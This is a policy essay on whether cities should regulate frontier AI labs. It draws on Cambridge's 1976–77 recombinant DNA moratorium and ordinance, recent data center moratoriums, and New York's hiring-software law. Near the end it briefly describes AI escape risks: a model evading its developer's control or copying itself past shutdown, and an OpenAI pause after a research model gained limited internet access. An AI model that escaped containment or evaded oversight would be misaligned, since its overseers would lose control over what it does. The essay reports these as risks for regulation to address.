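# Should local governments be able to restrict AI labs as Cambridge restricted recombinant DNA research?

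## What Cambridge did about recombinant DNA in 1976 and 1977, and what came of it

In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the gene-splicing research at Harvard University and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). A board of residents studied the work, and in February 1977 the council let it go ahead under a city ordinance. Some writers now offer the episode as a model for governing frontier AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. Others answer that the risks from AI extend beyond any one city and need national or international rules.

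The research used recombinant DNA, which biologists make by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms, a technique that was new in the early 1970s. The council acted under its police power, a government's general power to protect health, safety and welfare. American cities have this power only as far as their state grants it. A higher government's law can always displace a local rule of this kind, which is called preemption.

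### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

To make recombinant DNA, a researcher takes a small piece of DNA from a bacterium, cuts it open with an enzyme, cuts a gene from another organism in the same way, and lets the pieces join. The researcher then puts the hybrid molecule back into the bacterium, where it copies itself whenever the cell divides. Richard Berger explained why this worried people in *Government Regulation of the Pursuit of Knowledge* (1978). The usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Nobody knew how a transplanted gene would behave there, and nobody could retrieve an organism that had escaped and begun to multiply.

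Biologists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues published a letter asking for a voluntary moratorium on two kinds of experiment: giving bacteria resistance genes of a type their species lacked, and joining genes from animal viruses to plasmids, the loops of bacterial DNA that serve as carriers. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* recounts that the letter also called for a meeting on the hazards. That meeting took place in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference center in California. By then, the historian Robin Wolfe Scheffler writes in *Asilomar Goes Underground* (2025), the discussion was about under what conditions to do the research, and no longer about whether to do it.

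The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency that paid for most American biomedical research, released its guidelines on June 23, 1976. They banned a few experiments, such as those with DNA from organisms that make potent toxins, and set the level of physical containment a laboratory needed for the rest. P1 was an ordinary laboratory. P3 required controlled access and negative air pressure, so that air flowed in and not out. P4, the standard of biological-warfare laboratories, added air locks, showers and treatment of all waste. A second scale, with grades such as EK2, rated how poorly the host bacteria would survive outside the laboratory. Berger pointed out that the guidelines bound only researchers with NIH grants and that the only penalty was loss of the grant, so a company spending its own money could ignore them.

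### The hearings and the moratorium

Harvard wanted a P3 laboratory inside its existing biology building. In February 1976 it advertised a public meeting about the renovation in the classified pages of a local newspaper. The notice did not mention recombinant DNA, and few people came. Several Harvard biology professors objected to the plan, and some of the worried scientists invited a city councillor, Barbara Ackermann, to watch a university committee review it. On June 8 the *Boston Phoenix*, a weekly, put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. In that article Daniel Branton, who chaired Harvard's biohazards committee, asked why anyone would single out Cambridge when people came to Harvard from all over. If an organism escaped, he said, "we might as well be talking about the world." He apparently meant this to calm people, but it is also the argument that a city is too small to govern such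 a risk.

Mayor Alfred Vellucci was not reassured. He had quarreled with Harvard for years and had once proposed paving Harvard Yard for parking. His voters lived in industrial East Cambridge, near their workplaces. He convened hearings for June 23, the day the NIH guidelines came out, and July 7. In MIT's *Hypothetical Risk* (1976), a recording of the hearings, he tells the Harvard delegation to "refrain from using the alphabet", since most people in the room were laymen who did not know the abbreviations. He wanted to know whether the experiments would be safer in a P4 laboratory in some empty part of the country. Scheffler credits him with treating the hazard as a matter of city public health, when scientists had treated it as a matter for research policy or laboratory staff safety. Massachusetts cities had long had broad powers over causes of sickness.

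On July 7 the council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium. It later voted unanimously to extend the moratorium by three months, which is why some accounts describe a six-month halt.

Accounts also differ on which experiments had to stop. Scheffler writes that the moratorium covered all recombinant DNA work in the city, and *A Controversy On Tape*, a history of the wider American debate, agrees. But the earliest account, Science for the People's *Current Opinion* (1976), limits it to experiments at P3 and P4, as does Berger two years later. The narrower version is almost certainly right. Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wanted a halt to nearly all such work and complained that the less restricted experiments at Harvard and MIT were continuing, which it would have had no reason to do if the moratorium had covered them.

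It is harder to tell whether the moratorium was an order or a request. Berger wrote that the council "imposed" it; Science for the People called it a "good faith" moratorium. The evidence about its extension is better. Daniel Hayes, by then head of the residents' board, told the Harvard student newspaper that the board and the university scientists had agreed on the extension and brought it to the council as a fait accompli (Strike, *Council Extends DNA Experiment Ban; Wald, Meselson Debate Gene Research*). Matthew Meselson, head of Harvard's biochemistry department, said he had no objection. The halt looks most like a request backed by a threat. The universities complied, so nobody learned what the city could have done if they had refused.

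### The review board

The council let the city manager, James Sullivan, choose the members of the Experimentation Review Board. In a letter of August 6, Sullivan (1976) told the councillors that he had rejected two designs. He decided against mixing supporters, opponents and neutral members because the two sides would have tried to win over the neutral ones. He also decided against a panel of biologists, since the issue had reached the city through a quarrel among biologists and he doubted he could find any who had not already taken a side. He appointed residents instead and asked them only whether the P3 research proposed for Cambridge might harm public health within the city.

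None of the members did research in the field, but they were not a random sample of residents. They included a physician certified in infectious diseases, a public health nurse, a structural engineer, a former mayor, a former councillor, a nun who worked as a secretary at a Catholic hospital, and Sheldon Krimsky, a policy scholar at Tufts University who later became the main chronicler of the affair.

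Sullivan's letter lists nine members. According to Park and Thacher's *Dealing With Experts* (1977), the chair, who was also the city's acting health commissioner, gave up his vote over a possible conflict of interest, which would leave eight voting members. Cambridge Day (2026), a local news outlet, puts the number at seven in a fifty-year retrospective, but nothing from the time supports that.

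The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25 hours, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing 'God's Law'*. Its witnesses ranged from NIH officials to laboratory technicians. The members thought of themselves as a citizens' court, and Scheffler reports that they wanted proof of safety "beyond all reasonable doubt". Taken literally, that standard would have ended the research, because nobody in 1976 could meet it. Krimsky wrote afterwards that many of the scientists' assurances rested on analogy and on extrapolation from very little data. In practice, the board seems to have accepted that doubt would remain and asked for more precautions than NIH had.

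Many scientists thought the exercise was misconceived. William McGill, the president of Columbia University, said that only the best scientific minds, analyzing experimental results, could resolve a question of safety. Berger replied that experts can estimate a risk but have no special standing to say how much of it other people should bear. The board made a similar argument in its report, writing that the pursuit of knowledge could not justify risks to the public "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks."

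The board unanimously recommended allowing the research to proceed under the NIH guidelines with extra safeguards. It sent its report to the health commissioner on December 21, 1976, and the council received it on January 5. The board also asked the federal government to extend the guidelines to industry and to keep a national registry of people who worked with recombinant DNA.

### The ordinance, then and now

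Vellucci first tried for a complete ban. When that failed, he voted with the other eight councillors for the board's plan on February 7, 1977, but filed an affidavit recording that he still opposed it, as Dalton reported in *City Council Approves DNA Research*. Ackermann, who had steered the measure through, argued against a ban by saying that if scientists could not work in their laboratories, "they'll do it in their basements in Belmont", the next town over.

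The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) applied the NIH guidelines to every recombinant DNA experiment in the city, whoever paid for it. That was the largest change, because it turned the conditions of a grant into law. On top of the guidelines it required the following:

- Each institution had to write a safety manual, train its laboratory workers, and seat on its own biohazards committee at least one outsider whom the city approved.
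- P3 experiments had to use host bacteria of at least grade EK2, and nothing more hazardous than that combination could take place in Cambridge at all.
- Institutions had to test the resulting organisms for antibiotic resistance, try to detect any escape into their workers' bodies (gut bacteria included), and report unusual illnesses to the city.
- A new Cambridge Biohazards Committee would review proposals and visit the laboratories.

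Violators faced a fine of $200 a day, and the health commissioner could close the facility. If NIH moved an experiment to a lower containment level than it had required in June 1976, the change did not apply in Cambridge until the city committee approved it.

A 1993 version of the ordinance is still in force. Under the City of Cambridge's *Recombinant DNA Technology* (1993), anyone who wants to use recombinant DNA needs a permit from the health commissioner, approved by what is now the Cambridge Biosafety Committee, and must renew it every year. Permit holders agree to inspections and share the cost of the committee's staff and consultants. Each institution's own committee must include at least one representative of the surrounding community. Work at BL4, the modern name for P4, remains illegal in the city. If NIH abolished its guidelines, the last version would remain binding in Cambridge.

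The fine is now $300 per violation per day, too little to matter to a biotechnology company, so the important power is closure. The commissioner must give notice and hold a hearing before revoking a permit, but can shut a laboratory at once and hold the hearing afterwards if there is an immediate and severe threat to public health. About 130 companies hold permits, according to Cambridge Day.

### What it cost the scientists

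Until Harvard finished its P3 laboratory, its biologists had to borrow bench space at MIT (which already had one), at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, or farther away. It is hard to say how much of that delay the city caused and how much was ordinary construction. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate at MIT, complained to the university's provost that the ordinance forbade work he wanted to do that was "legal by NIH." The city's health commissioner, Melvin Chalfen, conceded that many biologists felt "severely handicapped" against colleagues elsewhere. But he argued that if no host organism was safe enough for an experiment, that was a reason to create one.

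Walter Gilbert, a Harvard scientist who shared the 1980 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, feared that the rules would slow his laboratory. He went abroad for a time and did pivotal gene-cloning experiments at Porton Down, Britain's biological-warfare research center. The ordinance had moved any danger from those experiments overseas without reducing it. Gilbert's trip shows how easily a determined researcher could get around a city rule, though a group with fewer connections would have found it harder.

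### Biogen, the Genetics Institute and the towns that followed

Cambridge soon neglected the ordinance. By the spring of 1979 the city's biohazards committee had lost so many members that its chair warned it would soon be unable to enforce anything. Another ordinance, passed in 1978, had also accidentally repealed the recombinant DNA rules. The error came to light in 1980, when Biogen, a new biotechnology company with Gilbert among its founders, wrote to ask what rules it would have to follow. The best-known local science law in the country had not been in force for about two years, though perhaps little changed in the laboratories, because Harvard and MIT still had to follow NIH rules as a condition of their grants.

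Biogen then helped the city write a replacement for the 1977 ordinance, which dealt with research in small volumes, because the company wanted to grow engineered bacteria on an industrial scale. Residents of East Cambridge were alarmed, and the reconvened board discovered that century-old wooden sewer pipes served much of the neighborhood and leaked into basements. Biogen agreed to sterilize its waste on site, monitor its workers' health and pay fees. It refused a full public review of its permit every year, arguing that the city could then withdraw permission for a plant worth millions of dollars, and got an annual inspection instead. The council passed the revision in April 1981 by 8 to 1, with Vellucci against. In The Harvard Crimson's *Council Extends Regulations on DNA*, Councillor Saundra Graham defends strict enforcement by saying that "you cannot leave it up to private industry to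 regulate themselves."

The absence of rules hurt a second company, the Genetics Institute, founded by the Harvard biochemist Mark Ptashne. In late 1980 it picked a site in neighboring Somerville, which had no ordinance. Two hundred residents came to question the plan, and the aldermen began to talk of banning the research. The Harvard Crimson's *DNA Firm Withdraws Bid Amid Regulation* reports that, according to one alderman, company officials had told him they "couldn't win" without his support. The company withdrew and tried Boston, where neighbors of the hospital district organized against it and the city passed an ordinance much like Cambridge's. In 1982 it moved to Cambridge. Vellucci, by then interested in jobs and taxes, told its chief executive in private that he would "roast" him at the public hearing but wanted the company in the city.

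By 2024 about ninety communities in the Boston area had rules of their own, though fear of the research was less and less the reason for adopting them. From the early 1990s the Massachusetts Biotechnology Council, the industry's trade group, urged towns to adopt a model ordinance based on the Cambridge one. In 2009 it began rating towns from bronze to platinum on how ready they were for laboratories. Its model ordinance left approval to the local board of health and did not include public hearings. The permit system therefore spread without the jury of residents, which is the part most people remember.

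### Did it work?

Krimsky concluded in his 1982 history of the controversy that national events soon overtook the local debates. He was right about university research. None of the 1977 and 1978 bills in Congress became law, scientists' fears subsided, and NIH guidelines remained the main control. But those guidelines didn't apply to companies, and Scheffler estimates that commercial work soon made up 95 percent or more of all use of the technique. Local rules were often the only binding ones for commercial work.

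In 2008, Nichola Lowe and Maryann Feldman went further and suggested that the rules helped the industry to grow. Scheffler examines the case using company and city records. Biotechnology firms had to spend borrowed money on buildings that were hard to use for anything else, and their lenders feared that public opposition would delay construction. Strict but settled rules made a city's permit valuable, and banks and landlords asked the Cambridge committee for proof that a firm had been through the process.

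This is persuasive about why firms put up with the ordinance, but much weaker as an explanation of the boom. Biogen's American advisers told their European colleagues that being near MIT or Harvard was "of key importance", and that this in effect meant Cambridge. The rules came up afterwards, as a reason to prefer Cambridge to Somerville or Malden. California's industry grew quickly under looser local rules, and companies such as Genentech and Cetus chose towns where they expected less interference. The universities probably explain why the cluster formed in the area, and the ordinance probably explains some of the choices firms made between towns a few miles apart. The ordinance also reassured the public, though to some extent it was calming a fear that the city's own hearings had helped to spread. Bob Neer, a resident who later helped write the rules for companies, told Cambridge Day that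 people had also taken the scientists' voluntary pause as an admission of guilt.

Cambridge Day reports no known public health crisis from the research in Cambridge "or anywhere else". It is hard to credit the ordinance for this, because places without Cambridge's extra safeguards did just as well. Containment also failed at times without any known disaster. In June 1982, a Biogen technician poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink, and the company's president took samples from the sewers. The danger was most likely small all along, although guidelines that pushed researchers to use weak strains of bacteria may have helped keep it small.

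That also bears on the complaint from Science for the People, which had some merit in 1976. The ranking of experiments by danger was largely guesswork, as Berger agreed, and the moratorium did not cover the experiments with the fewest physical barriers. A wider halt would have been a reasonable precaution given what people knew then, though it turned out that it would have had no benefit. The board deserves credit for letting the research continue when it could not rule out harm, but its additional safeguards were never really tested.

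The geneticist George Church, who worked under Gilbert in those years, told The Harvard Crimson that the fears of 1976 were both overblown and "under blown". He said that almost all of them concerned accidental release, and that people ignored the possibility of someone using the technique to do harm on purpose.

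## The case for local control, and what cities have done about AI so far

The fiftieth anniversary of the Cambridge hearings fell in June 2026, during a national argument about AI. The MIT Museum and a local theater company restaged the hearings in the council's chamber. On June 12 the museum also held a symposium on topics from the 1976 debate to AI and synthetic biology. Phillip Sharp, an MIT biologist who co-founded Biogen, and Ann Sharp helped pay for the symposium, according to Cambridge USA's *Existential Risk, Emerging Technology, and Democracy*.

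The museum's director, Michael John Gorman, complained in the *Observer* the next month that people arguing about AI see only two options, "reckless acceleration or fearful prohibition" (MIT News reprinted the passage). Gorman called the Experimentation Review Board a third path that "runs through the public rather than around it." In a longer extract in MIT STS's *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer* (2026), Gorman conceded that recombinant DNA was "a contained problem in a handful of laboratories", while AI is already in clinics, courts and classrooms. Gorman took this as a reason for more public involvement, but it is at least as good a reason to doubt that one city's residents are the right public to involve.

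Luis Campos, a historian of science at Rice University who helped create the play, makes a more limited claim. In Rice's *From recombinant DNA to AI*, he compares how people weighed the prospects and risks of new technology during the recombinant DNA debate with how they do so now, focusing on who gets a say. The comparison doesn't settle which government should consult them.

Marc Aidinoff and David Kaiser make the fullest argument from the Cambridge precedent in *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. They examine Cambridge alongside postwar nuclear secrecy and the polygraph, and conclude that self-policing by experts is never enough. They argue that the Asilomar meeting, often presented as an example of scientists governing themselves responsibly, was a small part of a longer process, and that residents of Ann Arbor, Princeton, Berkeley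 and several other places also argued over the federal guidelines before accepting any rules. They add that no historical case is a perfect analogy for AI.

Others have preferred Asilomar as the model. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, held an invitation-only conference, published a set of principles, and later called for a temporary pause on AI research so that experts could work out rules. Blue and Hogan (2024) object that the institute copied Asilomar's faults along with its format. But Asilomar had one advantage over Cambridge in that its guidelines were national.

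### A citizens' board and a power to forbid

People who discuss "the Cambridge model" often conflate giving a city the power to stop research with creating a board of ordinary people who hear evidence and make recommendations. Any level of government could create such a board. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a one-day event with 99 people that led to recommendations for the Scottish and UK governments. DemNext's *Public deliberation can’t be an afterthought in AI governance* argues that whether to put facial recognition in schools is a democratic question rather than an engineering one. Neither the event nor the argument depends on a city having the power to prohibit anything.

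The other proposal is to give a city the power to forbid research. Cambridge had both the board and at least the threat of a ban, and the threat probably made the board more effective. Aidinoff and Kaiser point out that a complete ban was possible if the board failed to agree on rules that the council would pass, so Harvard and MIT scientists had a strong reason to come and explain their work. An AI company facing a purely advisory board could send someone from its public affairs office. But a state legislature or Congress could back a board of residents with the threat of a ban just as well as a city could, and could reach more of the companies.

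### Four claims for local control

The case for giving cities the power themselves rests on four claims, and they are not equally good.

**People exposed to a risk should have a say in it.** Protesters made this argument with signs that read "No recombination without representation", and Vellucci told the June 1976 hearing that "all of us stand to be affected by the outcome". But Vellucci said this would be true wherever the research took place, which makes it an awkward argument for city control. If an AI model helps someone make a pathogen, people who live near the developer's office are in no more danger than people in Ohio. A defender could answer that some public voice is better than none, which is fair when nobody else is being asked, but the argument still supports a large electorate more than a small one. It is far stronger for the neighbors of a data center, who breathe the exhaust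 and share the power grid.

**Lay people can judge technical risk if they hear both sides.** Gorman writes that the board's members "were trusted to weigh an existential risk, and they rose to it." But the danger was probably small, so a good outcome is weak evidence about how such a board would handle a large one. The members also started with a finished rulebook, the NIH guidelines.

AI would also be harder for a lay board to judge because, as DemNext notes, a handful of private firms hold most of the expertise. In 1976, eminent biologists contradicted each other in public. Cambridge Day recalls that the scientists in favor of the research had the more polished argument, and AI companies have the money to polish theirs. The best reply is that the Cambridge board heard that argument and still asked for extra safeguards. Lay judgment probably works when, as in Cambridge, experts disagree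 openly, hearings last for months and there is a technical standard to amend. A city would struggle to recreate those conditions for a frontier lab unless it could make the lab hand over documents.

**Public review builds trust and gives firms stable rules.** Sharp told GBH News that the settled guidelines "took away a lot of uncertainty" for Biogen. David Clem, a councillor in 1976 who became one of the main developers of Kendall Square, the city's biotechnology district, agrees. Both men profited from the boom that followed, and nearby universities explain more of it than the ordinance does. Jonathan King, an MIT professor who testified about the dangers, wanted stronger rules but says the city's rules "didn't stop our colleagues from becoming millionaires and billionaires". The best-supported version of the claim is that the rules did the industry little harm.

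The value of stable local rules to an AI company depends on what it is building. Biogen was investing in a plant it could not move, and so is any company that builds a data center. In New Mexico, Oracle has taken steps to protect itself from the cost of delays to the $165 billion Project Jupiter. Davis and Olson (2026), in *The $10 trillion AI buildout so far isn't stopping*, attribute those delays partly to local opposition and permitting. Moving researchers who write code to an office in the next town is much cheaper than moving a data center, so a frontier lab has less to gain from a city's promise to leave it alone.

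**Cities can act while higher governments do not.** According to the Berkman Klein Center, Aileen Nielsen argued in *Nature* in January 2024 that American cities regulate private use of technology more actively than the federal government does, but thought the likely effects unclear. Experience with data centers since then supports Nielsen's first point. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) describes governors and state lawmakers hesitating to follow New York's statewide moratorium while cities and counties went ahead. Lauren McLean, the mayor of Boise, Idaho, said she was acting "in the absence of a statewide moratorium". Cities have less room to regulate frontier models themselves, and California, home to most of the leading labs, has barred its cities from writing their own rules.

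The usual objection is that acting first achieves nothing if the data center gets built somewhere else. Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026) argues that demand for computing survives a ban and the facility "simply goes elsewhere", taking its tax payments with it. Supporters of bans concede some of this. AI Now Institute's *Bans and Moratoriums* warns that developers may turn to neighboring states with weaker protections, and says this is why the federal government matters.

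How much the objection matters depends on why people oppose a project. Moving a data center to another county solves the problem for opponents worried about noise or the water supply, but not for those worried about what the models can do. The move could make things worse for them if the new county scrutinizes the project less.

### What local votes on data centers have changed

According to Davis and Olson, American local governments had passed more than 300 data center moratoriums by late October 2026. They passed 173 in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026) gives a higher figure, which includes bans. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. An April tally in *Moratorium Nation* (2026), for example, found 222 measures, but it included pauses on solar farms, wind farms, batteries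 and cryptocurrency mining, and 50 of the measures had already lapsed or been replaced.

Voters have mostly backed these restrictions. Of the 47 local ballot measures on data centers decided in 2026 by November 4, 46 had results that favored tighter control (Greenwood, 2026, *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash*). This is good evidence that people want local power over large buildings near their homes, but poor evidence about who they think should regulate AI models, because that question was not on the ballots and such measures tend to appear where opponents have already organized.

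The tools are mostly those of ordinary land-use law:

- Edmond, Oklahoma, has stopped accepting rezoning and building-permit applications for data centers until June 30, 2027.
- Monterey Park, California, banned them permanently, with 88 percent of voters in favor, according to McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026).
- Port Washington, Wisconsin, used money. In April its voters decided by about two to one to restrict future projects, as Katzenberger reported in *Wisconsin city passes nation’s first anti-data-center referendum* (2026). The measure requires voter approval for tax incentives above $10 million.
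- Pennsylvania now makes local consent a condition of state permits, which gives its towns something close to a veto.

Port Washington also shows the limits of local control. OpenAI and Oracle are building a $15 billion data center there with the developer Vantage, according to CommercialSearch's *How Significant Is the Backlash Against Data Centers?*. The referendum covered future incentives but gave residents no say over what OpenAI trains there.

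Most of the moratoriums resemble the Cambridge one in form. Aton describes them mainly as pauses while officials write standards. Writing those standards can be slow. Marshalltown, Iowa, adopted a four-month pause in August, and in November its council argued over draft zoning rules for more than three hours before sending part of them back to the planning commission. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* argues that communities need safeguards and oversight for the facilities they allow, since demand for computing will continue.

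Many local governments are poorly equipped to provide that oversight. *The Infrastructure Equation* (2026) found that many in Georgia had limited capacity to evaluate how much water and energy a project would need in the long term, and no standard way to negotiate with companies worth billions. Residents often learned of a project from a zoning notice, or from journalists who had found filings under an anonymous company's name. This was little better than the notice Harvard gave in 1976 through a classified advertisement. *Beyond PUE* (2026) tried to assess three disputed facilities in Illinois, but much of the information it needed was unavailable without a formal audit contract.

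The two main estimates of how much this has slowed construction appear to conflict. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed projects in places with moratoriums and concluded that only about 2.3 of 21 gigawatts would probably be late, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. The firm expects 38 gigawatts to come online across the country in 2027. Moratoriums tended not to apply to the site, permit or timeline of the project they were supposed to stop. Some had no project to stop. Boise, for example, had no pending applications for the "mega data centers" it paused in November.

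Data Center Watch, a research group that tracks opposition to data centers, reports much larger numbers. According to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026), the group counted 45 projects worth $68 billion that local opposition blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2026, down from 75 worth about $130 billion in the first. The group sells reports on political risk, which gives it some reason to count generously, and "delayed" can mean many things. But it is also measuring something different, since opponents can hold up a project without a moratorium, for instance by persuading a council to refuse a rezoning. Fights over particular projects have probably had more effect than blanket pauses, but neither has stopped the national build-out.

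### The turbines in Memphis and Southaven

The dispute over xAI (Elon Musk's AI company, now called SpaceXAI) directly involves a frontier lab. In 2024 the company opened a data center called Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines that had no air permits. The Shelby County Health Department at first treated the turbines as temporary equipment that did not need permits. In July 2025, after protests from residents and environmental groups, it issued a permit for 15 turbines. The permit covered emissions and did not regulate the models that xAI was training.

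xAI put turbines for a second data center, Colossus 2, in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line and outside the Tennessee health department's authority. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that the company had built and run 27 turbines there without the required permits or the best available pollution controls. According to emails from regulators, the number of unpermitted turbines was 59 (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*).

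The federal Department of Justice tried to have the suit thrown out on constitutional grounds. Judge Debra Brown refused on October 19, but the court had not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law (Jones, *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*, 2026). Chen reported on November 1 that the case would go ahead (*Judge says xAI must face NAACP lawsuit on data center pollution*, 2026). Mississippi's environmental regulator held two days of hearings on permits it had issued for a permanent power plant at Southaven and upheld its own decision (The Daily Memphian, *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits*).

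On October 20 the Memphis council voted 7 to 5 for a 135-day pause on data centers, after an 18-month version failed in a tie. By then Colossus had been running for about two years. Local permitting had given residents some control over the pollution from one site, and the federal suit may give them more control over pollution from the other. These measures offer very little means of slowing the company's AI research.

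### Hiring software and face recognition

A few cities have regulated the use of AI directly. In July 2023, New York City began enforcing Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. An independent auditor must test the tool for bias by sex, race and ethnicity, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

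Very few employers appear to publish audits or notify candidates. Lucas Wright and colleagues, in *Null Compliance* (2024), checked 391 employers and found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. They could not say how many of the rest were breaking the law, because it applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does.

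The New York state comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found equally poor results. The city's consumer protection department had found one case of noncompliance among 32 companies. The state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible cases. Enforcement relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's helpline about hiring tools did not reach the right department.

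Part of the problem is the design of New York's law. Cambridge requires a permit before work with recombinant DNA begins, so the city knows which laboratories to inspect. New York has no register of hiring software, and a rejected applicant may never learn that an algorithm was involved. A city that wanted to regulate frontier models would do better to copy Cambridge's permit, though it would still need inspectors who could understand the models.

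A city can enforce rules on its own departments more easily than on private companies. In 2019 San Francisco barred its police and other agencies from using face recognition, and Cambridge passed a similar ban in January 2020. A council controls its departments' budgets, can demand their records and can order them to stop. It doesn't first have to prove that the law covers them, as it would with a private company. But the *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and in Austin, Texas, had got around their cities' bans by asking neighboring police forces to run the searches for them.

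## The case for national or international rules

The argument that cities are the wrong level of government to regulate a new technology dates back to the Cambridge ordinance. Harvard spent much of 1977 and 1978 trying to persuade Congress to override local rules on recombinant DNA.

### Harvard goes to Congress

*Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context* (Spivak, Cohen and Adashi, 2017) lists Berkeley, Emeryville, Princeton, Amherst and Waltham among the places besides Cambridge that made their own rules for recombinant DNA research, and Maryland and New York passed state laws. NIH director Donald Fredrickson disliked the trend, and in April 1977 he told a Senate subcommittee that until scientists understood the hazards better, "a common set of standards must everywhere exist" (Fredrickson (1977), in *Summary Statement*).

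Congress largely agreed on what those standards should be. Burke Zimmerman, who worked on the House bills, wrote that nobody proposed anything other than the NIH guidelines (Zimmerman, in *The Recombinant DNA Act*). Members disagreed about whether a town could set stricter rules. Senator Edward Kennedy of Massachusetts wanted a federal minimum that states and cities could exceed. So did Mayor Vellucci, who feared that Congress would "put the cities and towns out of business" and planned to ask the United States Conference of Mayors for help, according to Dahl, in *Senate DNA Bill Draws Vellucci Ire*.

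Harvard wanted a single national standard. It hired a lobbyist, formed a group called Friends of DNA with other universities, and drafted its own bill. A congressional aide called the version that reached the House "the Harvard bill in dressed-up form" (Chira, *Playing to Win*). Michael Brewer, who handled government relations for Harvard, argued that overlapping rules wasted effort and that scientists should not have to choose a university by its town's regulations. The White House was less sure. One of its aides said Cambridge seemed to have found a "liveable compromise" that the administration would hate to override (Chira, *Red Tape and DNA*).

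In March 1978 the House Commerce Committee approved a bill that let a local rule stand only if it was at least as strict as the federal one and necessary to protect local health or the local environment (The Harvard Crimson's *House Committee Passes Recombinant DNA Bill*). *Local Control of Recombinant DNA Research* (1978) describes the same bill as barring local standards, and contrasts it with one that a House science subcommittee approved two weeks later, which let a state regulate when "necessary". The difference may have mattered little, because "necessary" usually meant strict proof of significant harm. Under either bill, a town might have had to wait for an accident before it could act.

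None of these bills became law. In the spring of 1977 many researchers had asked Congress for uniform rules to stop towns from making their own, but by August their societies were fighting Kennedy's bill. One objection was that an eleven-member commission, including six non-biologists, would set safety standards (Fields, in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*). Zimmerman also blamed the bills' failure on a flood of procedural amendments. The scientists seem to have minded control by outsiders at least as much as control by towns, so there is some reason for suspicion when an industry says it objects only to who makes the rules.

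Joshua Lederberg, a Stanford geneticist and Nobel laureate, offered Kennedy a compromise on April 8, 1977. He complained that reopening the debate in every locality left researchers unable to know what the law required of them, and that people were using the hearings to raise matters unrelated to infection. But he agreed that Congress should not override the police powers of states and communities without compelling cause. Lederberg (1977) therefore proposed that federal law prevail for "hazards that might be argued to fall upon the nation at large", while states and towns could still deal with anything that placed "a special burden" on their own residents.

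This rule was sensible but hard to apply to bacteria. An organism that escaped from Harvard would have threatened Cambridge first and everyone else afterwards, so both halves of the rule would have covered it. The rule is easier to apply to AI, because the exhaust from a data center's turbines mostly affects its neighbors, while a cyberattack by a model could hit anyone.

### Harm that does not stay in the city

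California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, describes the harms at issue fairly well. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025)). None of these harms is especially likely to happen near the developer's office.

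The bacteria that went down Biogen's sink in 1982 entered one city's sewers, where the company could take samples, but an AI model with an internet connection can act on a computer in another country within a second. If the model managed to copy itself, the copy could keep running after the developer had shut down the original. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, 2026, after a research model gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

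The access in September was limited, so the incident is evidence that containment can fail, not that a model escaped. But the remedies were all internal to OpenAI, which now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has a system that can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of a halt order. A city could require controls like these in advance, as Cambridge required laboratories to monitor for escapes, but could do very little once they failed.

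Spillover also gives a city poor incentives. A city with a strict rule loses jobs and tax revenue, while nearly all of the extra safety goes to people elsewhere, so cities will probably regulate frontier labs too little. This is a good argument for a national minimum but a much weaker one for forbidding a city to go further, because people in Ohio have no obvious complaint if Cambridge gives up jobs and revenue for safety that they enjoy. They would have one if the rule delayed something useful to them, such as a model that speeds up medical research. The case for a uniform standard rather than a minimum therefore depends heavily on how much local rules slow AI down.

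### Labs that can leave

A few biologists took their experiments out of Cambridge, while the biotechnology companies mostly stayed. AI labs could leave more easily, and much of their computing already takes place far from their offices. In an August 2025 letter, OpenAI urged California to avoid a liability regime that "pushes [startups] out" (OpenAI (2025)). Companies have an obvious interest in exaggerating this danger, but a threat to leave a single city is believable.

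A lab's threat to leave is less believable against a large state, because the state can regulate products offered there wherever the lab has its offices. A lab can give up an office in one city far more easily than its customers in California. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes a "Sacramento Effect", in which companies fit their products to California's rules because the market is so big. Cato considers this harmful because it affects smaller states too. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* similarly expects SB 53 to work as a national standard, because companies are unlikely to keep different safety practices in different states.

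### Cost, expertise and China

People who make the patchwork argument, that the burden of many differing rules outweighs the protection they provide, often begin with the number of bills proposed. Fortune (2025) reported that 741 AI bills were pending in the states in March of that year. Most such bills fail. According to the Cato Institute, state legislators introduced more than 600 in 2024 and fewer than 100 became law, many of them about studying AI or about deepfakes.

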